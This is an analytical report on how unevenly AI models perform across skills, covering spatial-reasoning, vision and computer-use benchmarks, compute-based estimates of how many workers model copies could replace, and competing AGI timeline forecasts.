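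Outside coding, task length is often the wrong thing to measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite research that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and the success rates of OpenAI's agents differ more between two kinds of technical work than METR's curve would predict from a tenfold difference in length. Vending-Bench suggests that models have become much better at staying on course in non-coding work, but there is no short version to compare it with. The clearest evidence from real work points to a problem with short tasks. At METR's usual slope, an agent that completes 46% of tasks that take two to four hours should complete 80% of those that take about half an hour. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes, so on real research they fail at more of the short tasks than their record on long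 ones would suggest.

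## Trends in spatial reasoning, vision and computer use

AI models have failed some visual tasks that take a person only a few seconds. In one, the solver chooses which of four fragments fits a white gap in a honeycomb pattern. Young children can solve such puzzles, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the wrong fragment because it could not make out the exact outline, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

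*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides spatial reasoning into six abilities: estimating sizes and distances, judging where objects are relative to one another, working out a whole object from a few views, imagining a scene from another viewpoint, folding or assembling shapes, and combining all of these over many steps, as in finding a way through a building.

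### From guessing to half marks

In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025) set out to check claims including Aschenbrenner's description of GPT-4 as a smart high schooler. Their test, SPACE, adapts classic experiments on animals and people. In one task, the model watches a video of a walk that takes detours to a goal, then has to find a shortcut it has never seen. In another, it picks out a rotated copy of a 3D shape from four options.

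The best models of the time were close to chance on mental rotation, imagining another viewpoint and several navigation tasks, even when they saw a map from above. They did much better on some tests of attention and memory, especially when Ramakrishnan and colleagues replaced the picture with a grid of text characters.

Later in 2025, Cai and colleagues ran GPT-5 and competing models on eight spatial tests with about 24,000 questions. GPT-5 came first overall and reached human level at estimating sizes and judging spatial relations, but it remained well behind people at changing viewpoint, assembling shapes and solving multi-step problems. On the hardest tasks, the leading companies' models had no decisive advantage over open ones, which is not what we would expect if spatial skill simply follows general ability.

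BabyVision, a benchmark released in January 2026, has 388 tasks, such as following a line through a tangle or counting blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Adults scored 94.1% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. On the block-counting task, no model scored above 20.5%, while people scored 100%. The researchers also gave a shorter version to 80 children. Three-year-olds averaged about 40%, which hardly supports the paper's description of these as tasks that even three-year-olds solve "effortlessly". Six-year-olds averaged 65% and twelve-year-olds 88%. Most of the models scored below the three-year-olds.

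### Models released since July 2026

Much of that gap closed within eight months. In August, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that its small open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on BabyVision, or 85.6% when it could write and run code. If the full test is about as hard as the children's version, the model is near a six-year-old's level without code and a twelve-year-old's with it. Code probably helps because a program can enlarge part of a picture or compare two shapes pixel by pixel.

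Alibaba's researchers helped build BabyVision, so the company had good reason to work on improving its models' scores. Scores from different sources are also inconsistent. LLM Stats lists 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, while Qwen reports only 28.9% for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. The test conditions presumably differed.

Models have improved less at changing viewpoint. In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on MindCube, which requires a model to build up a scene from a few pictures and reason about parts it can't see. Sol scored 70.3%, slightly below the older Gemini 3.1 Pro's 74.2%. It scored 48.8% on the researchers' own six-option test, which combines finding objects, tracing outlines, and judging depth and orientation.

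Giving Sol specialist vision programs that measure depth, outlines and orientation raised its score on the researchers' own test by 24 points, but raised its MindCube score by less than 2 points. So better tools fix some of these weaknesses, as Aschenbrenner would predict, but not the difficulty with viewpoint.

The newest results come from BrickVision, a set of 1,000 questions about pictures of toy-brick piles. In *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) made the piles hard to describe so that a model can't rely on phrases like "the red one on the left". They also report results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that they trained on similar puzzles.

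| Model | Match a piece to its outline | Count small bricks on big ones | Find two identical stacks | Find the unpaired stack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0% | 25.2% | 74.8% | 84.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.2% | 8.4% | 11.6% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.4% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 1.5% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
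| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 91.6% | 95.3% | 64.7% | 79.9% | 82.9% |

General ability doesn't easily explain Astra's lead. On a broad index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which OpenAI lists in its announcement, Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the three models, with 63.1 to Astra's 61.2 and Sol's 60.9, yet it scored only 14.3% on BrickVision. Astra was also far ahead of Sol in some other areas, including the ARC-AGI-3 games, so OpenAI may have improved something that several of these tests share. Still, the index would be of very little use to a company choosing a model for visual work.

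### Larger models or more practice

The best evidence on the effect of model size comes from studies that compare many models on the same questions. *SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) gave 43 models a test of rotation and viewpoint on which people score 91.2%. Accuracy rose smoothly with size on some tasks, while on others the ability emerged only in larger models.

One common error was to answer from the camera's viewpoint when the question was about someone else's. For example, given two photographs of a person turning, a model might give the direction as the viewer sees it instead of using the person's own left and right. Models also tended to fail the tasks that took people longest, so models and people had difficulty with quite similar tasks on this test.

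Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *SPATIALAB*, used 1,400 questions about realistic, cluttered scenes. Within one family of open models, InternVL3.5, the score rose steadily with the number of parameters:

| Parameters | Score (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 31.6% |
| 2 billion | 33.7% |
| 4 billion | 43.3% |
| 72 billion | 54.9% |
| People | 87.6% |

The gain is a little under 4 points for each doubling in model size. If each further doubling added as much, a model would need to be about 400 times larger than the biggest of these to match people. One model family is too little evidence for a reliable forecast, but increasing size alone looks like a slow and expensive way to close the gap.

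Training models on spatial questions works much faster. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues collected about 8.5 million training examples, with extra material on changing viewpoint, and used them to train several small open models called SenseNova-SI. A training run took about three days on 128 graphics processors. The models outperformed GPT-5 at changing viewpoint and kept their general visual skills. Their best MindCube score was 85.7%, above the 70.3% that Zhou and colleagues later measured for Sol, although the two teams may not have used the same questions.

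Some of this improvement came from training on other questions from MindCube itself. On MMSI, for which researchers wrote every question by hand, the best SenseNova-SI score was 43.3%. Cai and colleagues did find that training on one set of spatial tasks helped with others that seemed unrelated, but the gains were levelling off, and they suspect that further progress will need a different approach.

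Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit. They had a model with 8 billion parameters solve problems with the specialist vision programs, turned its successful attempts into written explanations, and trained it to reason the same way without the programs. Its unaided MindCube score rose from 29.3% to 73.8%. The model that supplied its first examples, about fifty times larger, scored 49.3%. But the small model gained only 6 to 8 points on two MMSI tasks about camera position and movement.

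Specialist models can also do worse than general ones on a test they weren't trained for. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people scored 87.8% on a broad new spatial test and GPT-5.4 scored 61.0%. Two models built for spatial reasoning, SpaceR and Spatial-MLLM, scored 45.8% and 32.8%. These two are probably much smaller than GPT-5.4, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it shows that spatial training doesn't make up for everything else a large model has learned.

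Progress can be selective when model size stays the same. From Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B, the BabyVision score rose by 37 points, while the score on ERQA, a test of the visual reasoning a robot needs, rose by 3 points, from 62.5% to 65.5%, still well below the maximum. This is close to what the third view predicts, since some visual skills improved quickly and others barely changed. Larger models do improve broadly, as the InternVL family shows, but developers have closed individual gaps faster by training for them.

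### What words leave out

BabyVision attributes the failures to a single cause, which it calls the "verbalization bottleneck". According to the paper, a model converts a picture into something like a description before it reasons. The conversion preserves content such as "a red car on a road" but loses details such as the exact curve of a fragment's edge, which later reasoning cannot recover.

Yan and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They trained a small open model to trace tangled wires, either by reasoning in words alone or by also writing down the coordinates of each point along the wire. It got 24.4% right with words alone and 69.3% with coordinates. When they added text labels to the puzzles, reasoning in words beat using coordinates on wire-tracing and on both of the other puzzles they tried. The model therefore struggled with things that have no name, as the explanation predicts.

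In the same study, training Qwen3.5-9B on brick puzzles with reasoning in words alone raised its BrickVision score from 5.2% to 61.2%, and adding coordinates raised it to 82.9%. Most of the improvement came with words alone, so lack of practice was probably a bigger problem than loss of shape. Coordinates also brought no significant benefit on ordinary tests of spatial relations. Loss of shape can explain why models miscount bricks and lose track of wires, but not why they struggle with a change of viewpoint.

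Models also get directions wrong in text-only problems, where there is no image detail to lose. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* describes a text-only test of the geometry used in games and augmented reality. GPT-5.5 answered 93.8% of the 80 questions correctly, but all sixteen models failed a question that asked for the direction to a character's left, often giving the right instead. Snap's scoring program also rejected answers that left out a required step, so some models may have failed because of the form of their answer rather than a wrong direction. More thinking time didn't help, which makes sense if a model starts with the wrong convention and then reasons correctly from it.

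### Clocks and computer screens

Reading a clock is an everyday test of the same skills. ClockBench, from September 2025, has 180 analogue clocks, 37 of which show impossible times that the reader is supposed to spot. People scored 89.1%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%, and GPT-5 scored 8.4%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a later best score of 50.1% and contrasts it with another Google model's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That figure predates any model released since July, so the gap may well be smaller now.

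Some models read clocks worse when they reason at length. On the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, Qwen's largest vision model scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its reasoning version. GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. This fits the idea that describing a clock in words loses the exact angle of its hands, though the versions also differ in their training.

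Clock reading doesn't fit well with the view that checkable answers decide which skills improve. A program could draw millions of clock faces and check every reading, so developers could train this skill as easily as arithmetic. Karpathy's second condition, that a developer has to care about the skill, is a better explanation, since few customers pay for a model to read clocks.

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer. The model works from screenshots and uses the mouse and keyboard to complete ordinary tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People complete about 72% of these tasks. The best model's score rose from about 12% to 66% in roughly a year, according to Stanford HAI. R&D World (2026) reported that by June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 85.4% and GPT-5.5 had reached 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. In August,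 the small Qwen3.8-27B reached 84.3%, up from 63.9% for its predecessor.

Models went from near the bottom of this test to above the human score within about two years. The human score comes from the original version of the tasks, but the models' 13-point lead is probably too large to be explained by corrections to the tasks. METR had also found much shorter time horizons in computer use than in software, and computer use is the skill that matters most for counting copies of a model as remote workers.

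OSWorld's tasks are short, however. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, which gives partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in September and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol. Seeing the screen isn't the main remaining difficulty, since Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right control in professional software.

### The pace compared with mathematics and science

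Sol and Astra allow a comparison of visual and text-only progress over the same two months. Scores near 100% have little room to rise, so the last column of this table shows how much the odds of success (the percentage right divided by the percentage wrong) grew.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-6 Astra, September | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 times |
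| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 times |
| BrickVision | 18.9% | 68.7% | 9.4 times |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 76.9% | 92.7% | 3.8 times |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | 1.4 times |

By this measure, OpenAI's models improved about as fast at visual work as at text-only work, though the rate varied widely within each kind of work. One of the largest jumps in OpenAI's own results was on a visual test, transcribing printed string quartets, where the score rose from 0.19 out of 1 for Sol to 0.84 for Astra. Qwen's models improved much more on the visual test BabyVision than on the science test GPQA, where their score rose from 87.8% to 89.2%.

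The tests exaggerate how much visual skills are catching up with mathematics and science, because scores in those two subjects are nearly at their maximum. Those scores can't show much further progress, such as the two new results about the gaps between prime numbers that OpenAI reports Astra helped to prove. The fast visual gains are also limited to particular companies. Anthropic's BrickVision score rose from 14.3% to 26.1% between Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, which only roughly doubled the odds of success. Visual skills have clearly moved closer to human level since 2025, but it is unclear whether their gap with mathematics and science has narrowed.

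### Uneven within vision itself

Average scores for spatial reasoning hide large differences between individual skills. In *Show, Don't Tell*, GPT-5.4 trailed people by 18 points on questions about interacting with objects and by 41 points on questions about spatial understanding. Its main difficulty was keeping track of the relations between objects as the viewpoint changed. GPT-5 had the same weakness a year earlier, though it already estimated sizes as well as people did. Its successors have improved, but the ranking of their spatial skills from strongest to weakest has changed little.

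Astra has the most uneven scores of the models on BrickVision. It matched a piece to its outline 90% of the time but counted small bricks correctly only 25.2% of the time. People would also make mistakes in counting, since the bricks are small and the piles are crowded. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B got 95.3% of the counting answers right after training on similar pictures, so models can learn the task.

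## Forecasts of when counting copies as workers would become accurate

Many jobs include a task that models still do badly, and one such task can be enough to stop a copy of a model from replacing a worker. Epoch AI allowed for this by counting only work on tasks that GPT-5 could already do when it estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. Its estimate was about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

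### Turning tokens into workdays

The estimate covers one company and uses figures from mid-2025. Epoch first worked out how many tokens GPT-5 processed in a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures give a similar total. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens a message. Customers who use the model through their own software add a quarter as much again, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two results into a median of 19 trillion.

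The number of tokens that equal a day of human work is harder to estimate. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the count falls to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch's estimate of 7 million blends the two approaches. Aschenbrenner's assumption that people think at 100 tokens a minute would give about 400 million. Some earlier estimates divided computing power by that of a human brain, which in this case gives only about 100,000 workers.

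Both of Epoch's exchange rates apply only when GPT-5 can finish the task. When it can't, no number of tokens can replace a day of human work, and the same chips supply no workers for that task. Epoch warns that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees.

More chips raise the count without removing this restriction. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity to run agents grew as fast and GPT-5 still needed as many tokens per task, its 7 million digital workers would have become about 32 million by mid-2026. Another year at that pace would make 148 million, all still limited to what GPT-5 could do in 2025.

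In a similar calculation, Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimated that an H100 could do an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks that models could already solve. The world had about 4 million such chips at the end of 2024, which by this estimate could do the work of 8 million people, or around 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers. Milkweed projected that the share would reach 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027 if the cost of running models kept falling at least tenfold a year. But that decline was for output of GPT-4's quality, and a company that needs the best model pays much more. Even if the projection is right, it shows only that the world would have enough chips in 2027 to run a copy for every knowledge worker, whether or not the copies could do the work.

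### The last skill to cross

For a copy to count as a worker, every skill the job needs must have passed the chosen human tier. If models pass that tier on the job's n skills at times t₁ to tₙ, the count becomes accurate at

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Suppose an insurance company wants to use copies of an AI model to handle claims. The job requires reading documents, using the company's software and judging whether a claimant's story is credible, and models pass the average claims handler at these skills in 2024, 2026 and 2031 respectively. Counting each copy as a worker becomes accurate in 2031, when models pass the handler at the last skill. The average of the three dates, 2027, is of no use to the company, and faster progress in reading or using software would not make the count accurate any sooner.

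Under this rule, a copy counts as a worker only once it is good enough at every skill the job requires, so each job has its own date. Counting copies as workers could become accurate for translators years before it does for claims handlers, and it won't be accurate for the whole economy until copies meet this standard in every job. The rule assumes that each copy works alone, so companies that can split up a job will benefit much earlier.

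The rule also makes forecasts less certain than they look. If a job needs five skills and each has an 80% chance of crossing by the end of 2027, the chance that all five will have crossed is 33% (0.8⁵) provided the skills improve independently, and 80% provided they all rise together. The actual chance is probably in between, and closer to 80% the stronger the general factor is. The likely date for a whole job is therefore probably later than the latest of the likely dates for its skills.

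### Four axes and nine human tiers

Applying the rule requires a separate date for each skill, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis index provides some. It extends the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The Lab added axes because most people do almost perfectly on puzzles like ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models do the opposite, so a single number can't rank people and models correctly on both tests.

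In the new index, the expected score on a test is

c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the four a's are the weights of those abilities on that test. The test's difficulty is d, and c is the score from guessing, such as 25% with four options. As before, σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A test-taker whose weighted abilities equal the difficulty of a four-option test would score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

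The Lab also treats groups of people as test-takers, in nine tiers: average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, a committee tier for each of these three, top performers, and two tiers for high-school students. It estimates a range of plausible abilities for each test-taker instead of a single best value, then extends the recent trend in record-setting models until it reaches each human tier. The Lab chose names for the axes after seeing which tests defined them.

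| Axis | Some of the tests that define it | Best models, August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, another puzzle test | Probably above average people | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Reaching skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
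| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath | Above every tier | Already passed |
| Legacy QA (older quiz questions) | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Not tested | None |

Some jobs need a domain expert's level on the first three axes. Models passed that level in science some time ago and should reach it in fluid intelligence by spring 2027. The Lab forecasts that models will match expert committees at agentic work in mid-2027. A committee is at least as good as one of its members, so models should pass individual experts by then at the latest. Under the last-to-cross rule, counting copies as workers would therefore become accurate for these jobs between spring and mid-2027. For jobs that need a top performer, the date is mid-2028 or later.

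For skilled generalists, the date would be about September 2026. That date has passed, so if it was right, models released since then should be able to do a skilled generalist's job. In Hong's tests in November, none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, and OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. These results don't refute the index, because research staff are more specialised than the Lab's generalists, but they suggest that its dates are too early as dates for whole jobs.

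### How much the dates can bear

The Lab had only 6% of the possible scores, about six for each test-taker. With so few scores, separate runs of the statistical model produced different axes until the Lab assumed that a higher human tier is at least as good as a lower one at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the second builds some progress on weak skills into the estimates for models that lack scores on those skills. The Lab reduces this effect by basing its trend mainly on models whose abilities it can estimate well.

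The data on humans are weaker. The Lab's list of human scores has none for domain experts or top performers on the three puzzle tests that define fluid intelligence. Their position on that axis comes from the ordering assumption and from tests that depend only partly on the skill. No humans have scores on the tests that best define agentic capabilities. The committee of experts has three scores. One is the 35% that teams of mathematicians and strong students achieved on FrontierMath in four and a half hours. The other two, on tests of financial and legal work, measure how often experts agreed with each other, not how well they would do the work.

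In four of the ten runs, the human tiers are much lower on the agentic axis and somewhat higher on the fluid one. In those runs, models would soon pass every tier in agentic work but take longer to catch up on puzzles, so the forecast date would depend only on puzzles. Even in the other six runs, the widest intervals extend to about 2035.

The formula also adds the four abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. Suppose a test depends on two skills, each with a weight of 1. One model has abilities of 6 and 0, and another has 2 and 2. With a difficulty of 4 and no guessing, the uneven model scores 88% and the even one 50%. If the test instead required both skills at once, with a difficulty of 2 on each, the score would be the product of two curves, and the uneven model would score 12% and the even one 25%. Most jobs are more like the second case, and so is the last-to-cross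 rule. The Lab tried a formula of that kind, but the computation did not converge. It is unclear whether the additive formula makes the dates too early or too late.

A more serious problem is that none of the axes measures whether a model can learn permanently from a year on the job, a skill on which GPT-5 scored zero, or whether it can choose a good research question. Mollick describes Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI under a definition limited to intellectual work on a computer, and he notes that most jobs involve many other tasks. If an omitted skill is the last to cross the threshold, the real date will be later than any the index can give.

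Models may, however, pass domain experts on the fluid axis before spring 2027. The Lab wrote up its results in the last days of August 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which later saturated ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 isn't one of the tests that define the fluid axis, but it measures something similar. The Lab also acknowledges that its formula can mistake a saturated test for an extremely difficult one. Models released before Astra had already scored above 90% on both grid tests, which leaves little room for later models to show that they have passed the experts. An earlier crossing in puzzles would move the date for a whole job only if puzzles were the last skill to cross.

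### 2050 or 2027

A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a much later date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's survey from April and May. The panel's definition of AGI is a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person.

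The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Without that assumption, combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not would be some years after 2050.

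This definition is quite close to what counting copies as workers would require across all remote work, because the date depends on the slowest occupation. Matching the 90th percentile is harder than matching an ordinary worker, but mastering 90% of tasks is less than the count requires. In the ten-task example, a model that had mastered nine tasks would meet the 90% standard, but the company would still need people for the tenth.

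At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

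Lifland and colleagues expect AI to meet a harder standard than the panel's more than twenty years sooner, so a lower standard doesn't fully explain the gap between 2027 and 2050. Their second milestone requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, whereas the panel's requires beating the 90th percentile at 90% of them. Their first milestone is easier than the panel's, because it covers one occupation, AI research, and the panel asked about all occupations.

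The panel's other conditions explain part of the gap. A company might have such a system for some time before selling it, running it could cost more than five times a person's wage at first, and half of the panel would have to be convinced. The panel also had to allow for wars, regulation and voluntary pauses, which Lifland and colleagues mostly set aside. These conditions could plausibly add several years, but probably not two decades. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI research can quickly improve AI's weak skills, the loop that Amodei described and Reed doubts. If it can, the last occupation might be automated only months after AI research.

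Lifland and colleagues had quickly become much more confident about this. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

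Several extrapolations suggest that counting copies as workers would become accurate between February 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports on its own work. The forecasters concede that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. They also concede that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

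Small changes to such inputs move the date a lot. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used a simpler extrapolation in August to forecast an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed was doubling every 5 months, and that companies could do without the engineers at 20 times normal speed. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which he derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027. The forecast covers only software engineering, an occupation in which programs can check much of the work.

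Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of Astra, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Whether such a claim holds can depend heavily on the definition. ARC Prize, for example, requires a system to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. A company deciding whether to count copies as employees would do better to ignore the term "AGI" and ask which tier the forecast uses, which skills it covers and whether it requires all of them.

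### Which forecasts were too slow, and which too fast

The panel's poor record on shorter-range forecasts is a reason to doubt its 2050 forecast. Its median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more mixed results for 421 people's forecasts for 2025.

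| Who forecast, and what | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2025 exercise: Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| 2025 exercise: OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| 2025 exercise: FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
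| 2025 exercise: SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| 2025 exercise: yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Participants in the 2025 forecasting exercise were unusually bullish about AI, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. They still underestimated progress in revenue and hacking, and slightly overestimated progress in coding. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmarks may therefore not do much to indicate who is right about when machines will be able to do whole jobs.

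Some forecasts did predict faster progress than occurred. Todd finds that AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. In August, the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. An earlier grading, quoted in a comment thread on the blog Second Thoughts, put AI's effect on the speed of research at only 17% of what the scenario predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the same measure was five months ahead of the scenario. A swing that large suggests that nobody can yet measure this speed-up well.

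AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this prediction probably won't come true.

Cotra's forecasts are the most useful for the last-to-cross rule because they cover several kinds of skill. When her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 began to look too low, she raised it to more than 100 hours on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had also made ten forecasts about specific achievements. In each of five areas, she chose one achievement she thought was about 80% likely by the end of the year and one she thought was about 20% likely. She scored these forecasts in August in a post on the blog, *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

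AI was far ahead of Cotra's forecasts in mathematics. Several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and she considered her harder forecast, a paper good enough for a top journal, beaten in spirit. AI was a little ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in video and logistics. However, she could not find a clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, which she had thought 80% likely by December. AI was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, the harder task, which she attributed to poor reliability and judgment.

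She concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI. An average like this is a poor guide to when a copy could replace a worker, because the date for most jobs depends on skills more like planning the wedding, and her forecasts for those skills have not proved too slow. The early arrival of mathematics is therefore not a good reason to bring every date forward by a third.

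Forecasters have also underestimated how uneven AI abilities are. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revisits a prediction that time horizons would be about 4 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The ratio now seems to be around 20, and could plausibly be more than 100. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's. By these estimates, a model's time horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on ordinary company work.
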